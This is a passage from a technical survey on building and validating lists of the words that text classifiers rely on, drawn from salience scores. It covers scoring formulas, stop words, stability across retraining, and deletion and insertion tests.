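Here n is the number of occurrences, and a code with k occurrences or fewer scores zero. This table gives the fraction of the original score that remains under each rule, using natural logarithms:

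| Occurrences | Threshold of 5 | Du, k = 5 | Wang, λ = 4 | Wang, λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.003 | under 0.001 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.004 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.11 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.995 | 0.56 | 0.24 |

Du and colleagues' penalty almost vanishes after a few hundred occurrences, so common words are ranked by their average scores. Wang and colleagues' penalty still favours more frequent words beyond that point. With λ = 10, a word that occurs 1,000 times keeps about twice as much of its score as one that occurs 100 times, although both averages are already precise. The formula therefore moves the occurrence mean some way towards the document mean, which the developer may or may not want.

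The choice of λ affects which words appear on the list. Wang and colleagues found that the top 50 words for λ = 4 and λ = 10 overlapped by 56%, and concluded that the method is not very sensitive to λ. That overlap is far above chance, but 22 of the 50 words changed, which is a lot for someone who plans to read the list. The lists for λ = 8 and λ = 10 overlapped by 92%.

*Reliable Automated Triage in Spanish Clinical Notes* gives extra weight to words that are consistently important across patients. It calls this a modified tf-idf, although ordinary tf-idf gives less weight to words that appear in many documents.

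### A score that allows for chance anchors

Mor and colleagues handle both frequent and rare words by modelling how chance anchors arise. They assume that the words at non-anchor positions come from a background distribution p, in which "the" is common and "mouths" is rare. They also assume that a share α of the anchors is genuine, with words drawn from a second distribution q, and that the rest are mistakes, with words drawn from p. A word's score is its estimated probability under q, which is high if the word is common among genuine anchors.

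The estimate takes three steps:

1. Under these assumptions, a word's expected share of all anchors is r = αq + (1 − α)p.
2. The values of r and p that make the data most probable are the observed shares. For r, this is the word's anchor occurrences divided by all anchor occurrences. For p, it is the word's non-anchor occurrences divided by all non-anchor occurrences.
3. Solving the first equation for q gives q = r/α − (1/α − 1)p.

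Mor and colleagues set α to 0.5, so the score is twice the word's share of the anchors minus its share of the non-anchors. In an invented class of reviews with 1,000 anchor and 20,000 non-anchor occurrences, the result for three words is:

| Word | Anchor occurrences | Non-anchor occurrences | Square root of anchor count | Occurrence mean | Probabilistic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 60 | 1,940 | 7.7 | 0.03 | 2 × 0.060 − 0.097 = 0.023 |
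| broke | 40 | 20 | 6.3 | 0.67 | 2 × 0.040 − 0.001 = 0.079 |
| mouths | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 2 × 0.001 − 0 = 0.002 |

The square root, which is LIME's formula applied to anchors, ranks "the" first, and the occurrence mean ranks "mouths" first. The probabilistic score ranks "broke" first because that word accounts for 4% of the anchors but only 0.1% of the other positions. A single anchor can't raise the score of "mouths" very much, so the probabilistic score has a built-in limit on rare words, as the document mean does.

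The result depends on α. If α is 1, every anchor is genuine and the ranking is the same as for the square root. If α is 0.35, "the" gets a negative score and ranks below "mouths". A probability cannot be negative, so Mor and colleagues add a constant to all the scores and rescale them, which doesn't change the order.

Their real lists follow the same pattern:

| Formula | Top ten for genuine toy reviews | Top ten for spam reviews of home and kitchen products |
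|---|---|---|
| Square root | not, but, it, the, disappointment, to, this, broke, was, small | great, love, best, good, and, my, I, perfect, loves, ever |
| Occurrence mean | narrower, tipping, expanding, mouths, stains, tone, files, obscure, faint, health | castle, boys, visited, wars, kumar, vibrant, lavender, implement, farewell, silky |
| Probabilistic score | not, but, disappointment, broke, small, it, would, waste, only, price | great, love, best, excellent, perfect, loves, wonderful, happy, pleased, good |

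For both kinds of review, the probabilistic list shares six words with the square-root list and none with the occurrence-mean list. The probabilistic and square-root rankings can differ more further down. In tweets about the coronavirus, "corona" ranked in the top 20 for positive sentiment by the square-root score but around 750th by the probabilistic score.

Mor and colleagues deleted the listed words from the reviews and tweets and measured the average fall in the probability of the class. The occurrence mean's list produced the smallest fall, and the lists from the square root and the probabilistic score produced larger falls of about the same size. This is little evidence of how strongly the occurrence mean's words affect the texts that contain them, because the average covers every document of the class and deleting "mouths" leaves almost all of them unchanged. Mor and colleagues prefer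 the probabilistic lists because they find them more useful to read, and the lists above support this.

The score requires a yes-or-no judgement for each occurrence of a word, which Anchors provides. With another salience method, the developer could treat each document's top n tokens as anchors. *EMMM, Explain Me My Model! Explainable Machine Generated Text Detection in Dialogues* uses Mor and colleagues' method alongside the log-odds ratio with an informative Dirichlet prior, an older method for comparing the vocabulary of two collections. The older method adds a small count to each word, based on the word's frequency in background text. It then takes the log of the ratio between the word's odds in the two collections and divides it by its standard error.

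Suppose "broke" is an important token 40 times in genuine reviews and 4 times in spam, while "mouths" is important once in genuine reviews and never in spam. Suppose also that the two collections have the same number of important tokens. After adding 1 to every count, the scores are about 4.4 for "broke" and 0.6 for "mouths". Dividing by the standard error keeps the score for "mouths" low, because an estimate based on one occurrence has a large error.

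### What a threshold hides

A minimum frequency of five excludes a word that occurs in four of 10,000 reviews, even if the word determines the label every time. Such a word hardly affects the classifier's overall accuracy, but a spammer who discovers the word can put it in every message.

Saynova and colleagues removed 587 of 2,043 candidate words for the Moderates and 751 of 2,085 for the Social Democrats because they occurred in only one or two speeches. They reason that these words may be typical of a party in the data but may not help classify new speeches. That is a good reason to leave them out of a description of how each party talks, but a developer looking for faults would want to keep them, because relying on words that won't help with new texts is a fault in a classifier.

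Starting from individual errors can reveal words that a list of top words would miss. Ebert and colleagues took 200 comments that BERT had misclassified and picked out 28 whose predicted labels seemed inexplicable. For example, BERT had labelled a harmless comment ending in "ck" as toxic. The researchers searched the training data for comments with similar salient tokens. In the closest matches, "ck" came from swear words that people had broken up with spaces or punctuation. The search suggested a reason for 22 of the 28 errors. A search based on PMI did so for 20, but the researchers caution that the difference may not be significant because they judged the reasons by eye.

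A developer who suspects that the classifier relies on a particular rare word can insert it into 1,000 reviews and measure its effect in each, without waiting for more examples of it to appear.

### Removing common words

Many developers also delete very common words, using a fixed list of "stop words" such as "the", "of" and "is". Otherwise these words crowd the top of rankings based on total scores. In Saynova and colleagues' experiment, the top speech from LIME's procedure for choosing representative documents had the Swedish for "is", "the", "as", "we" and "to" among its ten most important words. Only two of the ten, "NATO membership" and "the coalition government", had any political content.

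Some common words rank high because of the salience method. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) found that BERT reduces the influence of frequent words by shortening the vectors it passes between positions, not by lowering the attention weights. The rank correlation between a word's frequency rank (1 for the most common) and the length of its vector was 0.75. A list based on attention weights alone therefore overstates the influence of common words. Multiplying each weight by the length of the vector would correct this without deleting any words.

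In other cases the classifier does use common words. Saynova and colleagues removed most references to parties and politicians from the speeches, and BERT still identified the party correctly 78% of the time. Two people who classified 100 of the speeches were right 58% and 56% of the time. A simple linear classifier did almost as well as BERT, and the words it weighted as predictive included the Swedish for "also" and "in particular". Saynova and colleagues suggest that both classifiers beat the human readers partly by detecting small differences in how often each party uses such words.

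The top ten LIME words were mainly general vocabulary in 1,789 of the 2,000 validation speeches and mainly political terms in the other 211. BERT classified 79% of the first group correctly and 88% of the second. General vocabulary includes more than stop words, but a list with only political terms would give a misleading picture of how the classifier handles most speeches. It would also hide a possible weakness, since general words may reflect the speech habits of a few frequent speakers and not those of the party.

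Stop words can matter for the task. The ten words with the highest average scores for dementia in Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde's main classifier included "out", "something", "anything", "well", "no" and "by". Hesitations and vague words can be symptoms of cognitive impairment, so deleting them in advance would be a mistake. But keeping them doesn't make the list reliable. The filler "uh" counted slightly against dementia, and masking the top-ranked words in each transcript had little effect on the predicted probability of dementia, or even raised it.

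Stop-word lists are also somewhat arbitrary. The list Mor and colleagues used removed "not", "but", "it" and "only" from the probabilistic ranking for genuine toy reviews but left "would". Saynova and colleagues avoid a fixed list by ranking words by the occurrence mean of their LIME scores. Political terms such as "left-wing government" then rank highest for the Moderates, while words such as "as" and "one" rank lowest but stay in the list. Another of their rankings uses only the words' embeddings, which tend to separate political terms from general vocabulary. A developer can use either ranking to split the class vocabulary into two lists and test the common words separately.

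## Whether the list survives retraining and resampling

Training a classifier involves random choices, all fixed by a number called the seed. The program gives some of the network's weights random starting values, shuffles the training texts and switches off random parts of the network at each step (a technique called dropout). Two seeds usually produce classifiers of nearly equal accuracy, but the class vocabularies can differ. A different sample of documents can also change the list. A developer with only one list can't tell which of its words would appear again with another seed or sample.

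### A hundred rounds of training

To find words that survive retraining and resampling, Rönnqvist and colleagues repeated the whole procedure 100 times on their 38,760 web texts. In each round, they reshuffled the texts, added a decision layer with random weights to the pretrained XLM-R model, and trained both on 67% of the texts. They then took the top 20 words from each held-out text that the classifier labelled correctly. After all the rounds, they dropped every word that had been selected in fewer than 70 of them.

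The filter changed the lists completely. Without it, the top ten words for informational description, a class that includes research papers and reports, were "lollies", "verdant", "especially", "endorsing", "forebears", "equations", "gerald", "colin", "indy" and "exaggerating". Their average scores were between 0.79 and 0.93, but "colin" made the cut in only three rounds and the others in only one. The highest-ranked word to pass the filter was "abstract", which made the cut in 98 rounds. It had ranked 45th without the filter, with an average score of 0.56.

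To collect 100 stable words for a class, Rönnqvist and colleagues had to go down to rank 22,940 on average and 67,859 in the worst case. They found no stable words for the "spoken" class. Its F1 score had a standard deviation of 0.23 across the 100 classifiers, almost as large as its average, so some of them had hardly learned the class.

### What the filter removes

Word rarity contributes to the depth of 22,940, which Rönnqvist and colleagues take as a measure of how unstable the scores are. A word can be selected only in rounds that hold out a text containing it. Each text has a 33% chance of being held out, so a word found in m texts of the class can be selected in a share 1 − 0.67^m of the rounds. If the word has a 50% chance of being selected from each held-out text that contains it, its expected selection frequency is 1 − (1 − 0.33 × 0.5)^m.

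| Texts of the class with the word | Highest expected selection frequency | If it makes the cut half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | 70% | 42% |
| 5 | 86% | 59% |
| 10 | 98% | 84% |
| 20 | Almost 100% | 97% |

A word that occurs in only one or two texts therefore has almost no chance of passing, even if every classifier relies on it. About half of the distinct words in a large collection typically occur only once, so many of the thousands of words above rank 22,940 may have failed for this reason alone.

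Rarity doesn't explain why the top ten words were unstable, though, and one of them, "especially", isn't rare. A word that appears in a single text would still be available in about 33 rounds, but nine of these words met the cutoff only once. In the other rounds, the classifier either mislabelled the text or gave the word a lower score.

A developer can separate the two effects by dividing the number of rounds in which a word makes the list by the number in which it was available. Suppose a word is available in 33 of 100 rounds and makes the list in 30. Its ordinary selection frequency is 30%, but its adjusted frequency is 91%. For "lollies", the adjusted frequency would be about 3% at most.

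The filter can also select common words too easily. As Rönnqvist and colleagues describe it, a word counts for a round if it reaches the top 20 in just one text. If a word occurs in 300 correctly classified held-out texts and has a 2% chance of reaching the top 20 in each, the probability that it does so at least once is 1 − 0.98^300, or 99.8%. This may be why "something" is on the list for song lyrics and poems, with a selection frequency of 97% and an average score of only 0.13.

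The support vector machines' lists look more stable than XLM-R's, with mean selection frequencies of 92% and 74% for the listed words, but the two figures are not directly comparable. For the support vector machines, a word counted as selected if it was among the 1,000 strongest for its class, and the researchers had already excluded words found in fewer than 0.05% of texts. Some of the gap is probably real, because training a support vector machine on the same data gives essentially the same solution every time, so its lists vary only with the data.

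The 74% average is also hard to reconcile with the printed lists. The top 15 words of the seven classes have an average selection frequency of 92%. Every listed word had to reach 70%, so the other 85 words in each class would have to be almost exactly at that threshold to bring the average down to 74%. The 74% may count the empty "spoken" list as zero. If so, the average for the other seven classes is about 85%, which removes more than half of the gap between 74% and 92%.

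### Measuring the overlap between two lists

Rönnqvist and colleagues had already run 100 rounds on the same corpus in 2021, with somewhat different settings, including a selection threshold of 0.6. Comparing the two sets of published lists shows how common measures of overlap work.

For informational description, the two top-15 lists share eight words: "abstract", "abstracts", "storyline", "faq", "faqs", "aspect", "introduction" and "downloads". The simplest measure divides the shared words by the length of the list, giving 8/15, or 0.53. The Jaccard similarity divides them by the number of distinct words on the two lists together:

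Jaccard = 8 / (15 + 15 − 8) = 8/22 = 0.36

Both measures are 1 for identical lists and 0 for lists with no words in common. When lists partly overlap, the Jaccard figure is always lower, so readers need to know which measure a paper uses.

| Class | Shared words out of 15 | Share | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interactive discussion | 13 | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| How-to | 8 | 0.53 | 0.36 |
| Informational description | 8 | 0.53 | 0.36 |
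| Narrative | 7 | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| Informational persuasion | 4 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| Lyrical | 4 | 0.27 | 0.15 |

These are low figures for lists that had both passed a stability filter. In 2021, "newswire" led the narrative list with an average score of 0.57 and was selected in all 100 rounds. In 2022 it was not in the top 15, even though the leading word scored only 0.36. The change of settings may explain this, but a word selected in every round of one experiment can still be missing from the next experiment's list.

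Neither measure accounts for order. Average overlap does, by computing the share of words the two lists have in common at every depth and taking the mean. The 2021 list for informational description begins "abstract", "geoscience", "faqs", "faq", "analysing", and the 2022 list begins "abstract", "storyline", "faqs", "faq", "aspect". The shares at depths one to five are 1, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and 3/5, with a mean of 0.70. A disagreement about first place lowers the average overlap more than one about fifth place, because it affects every depth.

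A correlation between two complete rankings is a poor substitute for measuring the overlap between their top entries. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) compared how several types of model ranked 47 features. The rank correlations were between 0.83 and 0.98, but the mean Jaccard similarity of the top fives was only 0.44. The high correlations came mainly from the many features that hardly mattered in any of the models. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, most of them irrelevant, a correlation could be even more misleading.

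### Separating the sources of variation

Each of Rönnqvist and colleagues' rounds changed the training texts, the scored texts and the seed. When a word dropped out, any of these could have been the cause. A developer can find out by changing one thing at a time:

| What changes | What stays the same | What disagreement reveals |
|---|---|---|
| The sample of scored documents | Classifier and saved scores | Too few documents |
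| The salience method's random choices | Classifier and documents | Noise in the scores |
| The training seed | Training texts, scored documents and salience settings | Differences between equally good classifiers |
| The training texts | Seed, scored documents and salience settings | Dependence on particular training texts |

**Resampling the documents** takes little computation because the scores already exist. From a class of 1,000 documents, the developer draws 1,000 at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all, and ranks the words again. Repeating this 1,000 times shows how often each word reaches the top 20. This procedure, called a bootstrap, fails for very rare words. A word found in only one document is missing from about 37% of the samples, but its occurrence mean is identical in all the others, so the mean looks perfectly precise. The developer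 should therefore exclude words below a minimum frequency before resampling.

**Rescoring** the same texts can change the results of methods that rely on random samples, such as LIME, Anchors and the usual estimates of Shapley values. Gradients and Integrated Gradients with a fixed baseline give essentially the same scores every time. In *More Than Words*, Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues (2021) ran SHAP ten times on the same classifiers and texts and compared the top quarter of the features. For BERT on film reviews, scoring whole sentences instead of tokens raised the Jaccard similarity between runs by a median of 0.62. Since the similarity can't exceed 1, it was at most 0.38 for tokens in at least half of the reviews. Token scores for a single review can therefore be very noisy, but much of the noise should cancel in an average over hundreds of reviews.

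**Retraining** with a new seed changes several things at once. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) tested them separately by training 100 networks that differed only in their starting weights, 100 that differed only in the order of the training examples, and 100 that differed only in dropout. On tabular data, different starting weights generally led to the least agreement about the top features. On images, the three causes differed less. The result may not carry over to BERT-type classifiers, where only the small decision layer starts from random weights.

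The comparison shows what would improve the list. If the sources of variation are independent, they combine roughly as follows for a word that occurs once per document:

variance of a word's average = variance between classifiers + (variance between documents + variance of the scoring noise) / number of documents

Suppose a word's salience score has standard deviations of 0.05 between classifiers, 0.20 between documents and 0.10 from scoring noise. With 500 documents, the average score has a standard deviation of 0.051. With 5,000 documents it is still 0.050, because adding documents doesn't reduce the variation between classifiers. Averaging over 25 retrained classifiers would reduce the standard deviation from that source from 0.05 to 0.01.

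**Resampling the training data** is the most demanding test. Xiang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *RoSHAP*, draw a bootstrap sample, train a new model on it, and score the examples that were left out. They give an example from cancer classification in which three different splits of the data all led to perfect F1 scores but to different top genes. Their formula combines the results of many runs into one score per feature:

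score = (share of runs in which the feature's total is not zero) × (median of the non-zero totals)² / (standard deviation of all the totals)

Suppose "terrible" has a median total of 20 in every run, with a standard deviation of 4. Its score is 1 × 400/4 = 100. If "verdant" has a total of 20 in one run out of ten and zero in the rest, its standard deviation is 6 and its score is 0.1 × 400/6, or about 7.

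In a simulation with 10 real features among 1,000, ten runs put eight of the real features in the top 12, as many as 1,000 runs did. A single run gave the strongest real feature a score of zero. The model was an ensemble of decision trees, which often doesn't use a feature at all. A neural network gives almost every word a small score, so the first part of the formula would make little difference unless a per-document cutoff set the low scores to zero.

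### Equally accurate classifiers, different words

Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues (2024), in *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models*, studied the effect of the random seed alone. They trained CamemBERT, a French model related to BERT, 200 times on the same 8,000 press articles to distinguish news from opinion. They picked 100 of these classifiers with accuracies between 95.0% and 95.7%, too close to justify preferring any one of them.

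They then chose two short texts that all the classifiers labelled the same way, scored the tokens with layer-wise relevance propagation, and correlated the scores of different classifiers. The correlation was 0.13 for one text and 0.38 for the other, where identical scores would give 1 and random scores 0. For one news article, two classifiers gave the most weight to punctuation, conjunctions and the first words of clauses, while a third emphasised "parties", "government" and "European Union". If this pattern held across the class, one seed would produce a list of function words and another a list of political terms.

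Two texts are little evidence, but larger comparisons also find disagreement. In *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers* (2021), Zafar, Donini and colleagues trained pairs of BERT-type classifiers that differed only in the starting weights of the layers on top. They compared each classifier's top quarter of tokens, using only texts for which both predicted the same label. With Integrated Gradients, the average Jaccard similarity ranged from 0.35 to 0.82, depending on the model and dataset. Random selections would score about 0.14, so the classifiers agreed far more than chance, but seldom closely. *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification* (2025) reports generally low agreement for speech classifiers, even though classifiers from separate training runs gave the same answer on the vast majority of inputs.

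How much the seed matters depends on the task. Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, trained 200 classifiers per dataset and measured how well each one's scores correlated with the average of the others' scores. In one dataset of ten-word sentences, "John" always marked one class and "James" the other, and the correlation was almost perfect. They then replaced "James" with random words, so that only the absence of "John" marked the second class. For that class, the correlation fell to about 0.7, because no word in the text could account for the label. The same problem is likely with classes such as "harmless" or "not spam", which may have no vocabulary of their own.

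The differences between real tasks were larger. Scores were more stable for classifiers that separated astrophysics abstracts from number theory abstracts than for those that separated news from opinion. Loncour and colleagues suggest that the two fields have more distinctive vocabularies.

Combining many texts and several classifiers can still produce a useful list. Bogaert and colleagues scored the same 1,000 test articles with ten equally accurate classifiers. They ranked the tokens that occurred at least ten times and kept those that reached the top 100 for at least five classifiers. This is a stricter test than reaching the top 20 of a single text, and using the same articles for every classifier removes the effect of availability. The news list included "AFP", "according to" and the days of the week, while the opinion list included "disaster", "imagine" and the exclamation mark.

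They used patterns in these lists to design nine new features for a simple logistic regression model. Its accuracy on articles from a different news organisation rose from 76.8% to 80.6%, so at least some of the patterns hold beyond the original source. The improvement on the original source was not statistically significant.

Ten classifiers give only a rough estimate of selection frequency. If a word passes in 5 out of 10 runs, the 95% confidence interval for its true selection frequency is about 24% to 76%. For 70 out of 100 runs, it is about 60% to 78%. But ten runs take only about two hours on one graphics processor, based on the roughly 12 minutes Bogaert and colleagues needed to train each classifier and score 1,000 articles.

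### Words that can stand in for each other

More training runs can't establish which of two words matters more if the classifier can use them interchangeably. For example, if "posting" and "host" always occur together in the headers of newsgroup posts, a classifier can rely on either one and be just as accurate. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved in *The Attribution Impossibility* that no ranking of such features can be faithful to each model, stable across retraining and complete (meaning that it orders every pair) all at once. They checked the proof by computer.

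Some equally good models rely more on "posting" and others more on "host". A ranking that is faithful to each model is therefore unstable, because it changes with the model. Always putting "posting" first would make the ranking stable but unfaithful to the models that rely more on "host". Averaging over many models and reporting a tie resolves this conflict.

Caraker and colleagues propose a test for deciding when to do so. After training M models, the developer takes the difference between the two words' scores in each model and computes:

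Z = average difference / (standard deviation of the differences / √M)

If Z lies between −1.96 and 1.96, the order is unreliable. Suppose "posting" scores 0.02 higher than "host" on average over 25 models, with a standard deviation of 0.10. The standard error is 0.10/√25 = 0.02, so Z is 0.02/0.02 = 1, which is too low to rank one word above the other. If the average difference were 0.06, Z would be 3 and the order would be fairly safe.

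Ties of this kind are likely in text because many words are near-synonyms or belong to stock phrases. They can also lower a word's selection frequency. If half of the classifiers rely on "posting" and the other half on "host", each word may have a selection frequency of about 0.5, and a threshold of 0.7 would remove both. The list would then omit the header, although every classifier relied on it. Counting the two words as one entry would prevent this.

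### Which classifier the list describes

Lists that combine 100 classifiers show what a training procedure tends to produce. They suit Rönnqvist and colleagues, who want to know which words in a corpus a type of classifier relies on. They also suit a developer who retrains often and wants to know which words will keep appearing on the list.

A developer checking a classifier already in use needs a list for that classifier. Suppose it marks films down for being sequels, but only 20 of 100 retrained copies do the same. Filtering by selection frequency would remove "sequel" from the list, even though the classifier in use has this fault. The developer should keep the classifier fixed and test the list only against new samples of documents and, where relevant, repeated scoring. Retraining is still useful afterwards, because if most new copies don't rely on "sequel", replacing the classifier with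 one of them may be the simplest repair.

### Stable lists that are wrong

A list can be perfectly stable and contain no information about the classifier. For example, the same texts and labels always produce the same PMI list. A salience method that consistently favours certain tokens, regardless of which words the classifier relies on, would also give stable results.

Zafar, Donini and colleagues tested for this by comparing a trained classifier with a copy whose top layers had random weights. The copy had not learned to assign the labels, so its important tokens ought to be different. These are the average Jaccard similarities for the top quarter of tokens, over four models and four datasets:

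| Method | Two trained classifiers | Trained classifier and copy with random top layers |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient L2 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Integrated Gradients (unsigned version) | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| SHAP | 0.65 | 0.29 |

With gradient L2, the trained classifier agreed with the random copy as much as with another trained classifier. This counts less against the method than it seems to, because the copy kept the rest of the trained network, which already represents some words more strongly than others. But it means a similarity of 0.68 between two trained classifiers is weak evidence that the method has found what they learned about the task. SHAP passed this test much more clearly.

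Loncour and colleagues' experiment with made-up sentences gave a similar result. In the class marked only by the absence of "John", no word present was evidence for the label, yet the scores of different classifiers had a correlation of about 0.7. Words at the beginning and end of the sentence and next to the replaced name tended to have the highest average scores.

A developer can run a similar check on a class vocabulary by randomizing the top layers in a copy of the classifier, then using that copy to make a second list for the same class from the same documents. Words that rank high on both lists may do so because of the salience method or the pretrained network, so they are the ones to test first by deleting them from real texts.

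## Testing whether the classifier responds to the listed words

A developer can use a class vocabulary to predict how editing a text will change the classifier's output. If "idiot" is on the toxic list, adding the word to a harmless comment should raise the probability of "toxic", and removing it from a toxic comment should lower that probability. The developer can check both predictions by running the classifier on the edited comments.

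### Inserting and masking words

Ebert and colleagues ran both tests on their BERT classifier for Wikipedia comments. They took their ten words from the training comments and tested them on the test comments. For the insertion test, they added each word separately at a random position in 10,000 randomly chosen non-toxic comments and measured the average change in the probability of "toxic". For the masking test, they replaced every occurrence of the word in the 8,858 toxic test comments with BERT's mask token. They repeated both tests on the ten words with the highest PMI and on 13 identity terms, such as "gay", "muslim" and "white", from earlier research on bias.

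| List | Rise on insertion (standard deviation across words) | Fall on masking (standard deviation across words) | Occurrences in toxic comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salience | 0.41 (0.08) | 0.34 (0.08) | 475 |
| PMI | 0.31 (0.19) | 0.22 (0.10) | 279 |
| Identity terms | 0.06 (0.08) | 0.12 (0.15) | 55 |

Inserting words from the salience list raised the probability by 0.10 more, on average, than inserting words from the PMI list. Five of the ten words are on both lists, so the other five salience words must have raised it by about 0.20 more, on average, than the five words found only on the PMI list. The result for salience is therefore stronger than it appears from the overall averages, though it depends on a handful of words and a single classifier. The effects of inserting the PMI words also varied much more, and some of those words, perhaps "nipple" and "lick", probably had little effect.

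An average over 13 words is weak evidence for Ebert and colleagues' conclusion that the classifier does not seem sensitive to the identity terms. If one term raised the probability by 0.33 and the other twelve by 0.04 each, the mean would be 0.06 and the standard deviation 0.08, as in the table. Such sensitivity to even one identity term would be a serious fault in a toxicity classifier. Elsewhere in the paper, a sentence objecting to disrespect towards gay people gets a toxic probability of 0.85.

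The masking figures must be averages over only the comments that contain the masked word. The ten words occur 475 times in the 8,858 toxic comments, so an average over all the comments would be close to zero even if masking always reduced the probability to zero. That count is surprisingly low for a list of mostly swear words. If it is correct, at least 94% of the toxic comments contained none of the ten words, so the list explains little about how the classifier recognised them.

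Inserting a word shows whether it can shift the prediction for a text that has little other evidence for the class, while masking a word shows whether the prediction depends on it. Like deletion scores, masking can miss a word when another word in the same text is enough to produce the label.

Neither test included random words as a control. Any stray word makes a comment slightly odd, and this alone might raise the probability of "toxic". It is unlikely to account for a rise of 0.41, but it could account for one of 0.06.

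### The area over the perturbation curve

The area over the perturbation curve is the usual measure of whether the words are in the right order, which changing one word at a time does not test. The developer removes the words of a text one after another, starting with the highest score, and records how far the output has fallen after each removal. The area is the average of these falls, so a ranking scores higher if the output falls most in the early removals.

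*Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the calculation with a linear model. Suppose four words contribute 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 to an output of 1.0. Removing them in that order lowers the output by a total of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, so the area is 0.75. The opposite order gives 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 1.0, and an area of 0.50. A random order averages 0.625, which a useful ranking has to beat. Saifullah and colleagues compute the curve in all three orders for their document classifier.

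The area also depends on the classifier. If the contributions are 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, a perfect ranking gets 0.90 instead of 0.75 because the model relies on fewer words. On one dataset, Edin and colleagues found that the highest possible area averaged 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another. An area of 0.25 would be nearly perfect for the first model and poor for the second. Edin and colleagues propose rescaling each result between the lowest and highest areas possible for that model and text. Without this correction, we can use the area to compare two lists for the same classifier, but not lists for different classifiers.

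A class vocabulary is a single ranking for many documents, and researchers have adapted the measure to this in two ways:

- Van der Linden and colleagues remove K words from every document, choosing the words in that document that stand highest in the overall ranking.
- Mor and colleagues remove only the top K words of the ranking, wherever they occur. A document that contains none of them stays as it was.

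Both versions average the falls over the documents. They also count the starting point, where the fall is zero, so they divide by K + 1:

area = (average fall after 1 removal + … + average fall after K removals) / (K + 1)

An invented class of 100 negative reviews shows how much the choice matters. Each review contains two words that affect the prediction. One is "the", and removing it lowers the probability of "negative" by 0.02. In 40 reviews the other word is "dull", and removing it lowers the probability by 0.30. In each of the other 60 it is a rare word, such as "turgid", that occurs in no other review, and removing it lowers the probability by 0.40. Suppose the effects add up and the salience scores match them exactly.

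The occurrence mean ranks the 60 rare words first, then "dull", then "the". The document mean ranks "dull" first (0.12), then "the" (0.02), then the rare words (0.004 each).

| Words removed | Ranking | Average fall after one removal | Average fall after two removals | Area for K = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K from every review | Occurrence mean | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| K from every review | Document mean | 0.13 | 0.38 | 0.17 |
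| Only the top K | Occurrence mean | 0.004 | 0.008 | 0.004 |
| Only the top K | Document mean | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.09 |

In the first row, for example, the area is (0 + 0.36 + 0.38) / 3, or 0.25. The occurrence mean does best when every review loses words, because each review loses its own strongest word first. It falls far behind when only listed words are removed, because removing "turgid" and one other rare word leaves 98 reviews unchanged.

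### Why two comparisons of formulas disagree

The published comparisons conflict in the same way. Van der Linden and colleagues tested LIME scores on two classifiers, an LSTM that labelled sentences as positive or negative and a convolutional network that sorted posts into twenty newsgroups. They removed up to 20 words from each sentence and up to 50 from each post, and compared the effect with that of removing random words. The occurrence mean did slightly better than the entropy-weighted score on the sentences, but the entropy-weighted score did better on the newsgroups, by a wider margin. LIME's own formula was only slightly better than random, and the words it ranked highest had no more effect than random ones when they were removed first.

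Mor and colleagues found that the occurrence mean performed worse than the other formulas they compared for DeBERTa, BERT and a logistic regression model. LIME's formula performed about as well as the entropy-weighted and probabilistic scores, although it had done badly in the earlier study.

The difference in the measure is a likely reason. The words on Mor and colleagues' occurrence-mean list are so rare that deleting them leaves almost every review unchanged. Van der Linden and colleagues' test deletes the highest-ranked words that each document contains, so a document without those rare words still loses others. The occurrence mean usually ranks a document's common words last. LIME's formula often causes words like "the" to be deleted first, but its list of 20 words still includes words like "disappointment" and "broke".

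Other differences between the studies may have contributed:

- Anchors gives a common word no credit at most of its occurrences, whereas small LIME weights can build up into a large total.
- Van der Linden and colleagues tested one ranking for all the classes together, and Mor and colleagues made one for each class.
- The classifiers and datasets were different, and Mor and colleagues used only texts of up to 200 characters.

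Running both measures on the same set of scores would show how much of the conflict comes from the measure.

A weakness of both studies is that they tested each ranking on the same documents they used to make it. If a word occurs in only one document, its occurrence mean is its score in that document. Removing words in order of occurrence mean is then close to removing them by the document's own LIME scores, so a good result partly shows that LIME explains single texts well. Many of those rare words would never appear in new documents, and the occurrence mean might lose some of its lead there.

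Mor and colleagues' baseline is also easy to beat. It ranks each word by the share of documents containing it that the classifier assigns to the class. A word that appears in only one document gets a perfect score if that document is assigned to the class, so the baseline favours rare words, as the occurrence mean does. A PMI list with a minimum frequency threshold would have been a harder test.

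For a developer who plans to read 20 words, removing only those words is the more relevant test. But the result depends heavily on how often the words occur, which Ebert and colleagues' masking average doesn't account for. As with salience scores, the simplest solution is to report each word's effect with the number of texts that contain it.

### The objection that the altered texts are unnatural

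Deletion tests, like the salience methods that remove words, can produce texts unlike anything the model saw in training, as *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) points out. The probability may then fall because the text is damaged, regardless of which word was removed. Insertion has the same problem, for example when a swear word is added to a sentence about railway timetables. Ebert and colleagues accept that their insertions can be ungrammatical, but argue that this matters little because many of the original comments are ungrammatical too.

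One response is to alter the input less than deleting whole words does. *Noiser* (2025) uses a test by Zhao and Aletras (2023) that randomly blanks out part of each token's embedding, in proportion to the token's salience score. In the version that removes important tokens, a BERT token with a score of 0.75 would lose about 576 of the 768 numbers in its embedding. However, the classifier wasn't trained on partly erased embeddings either.

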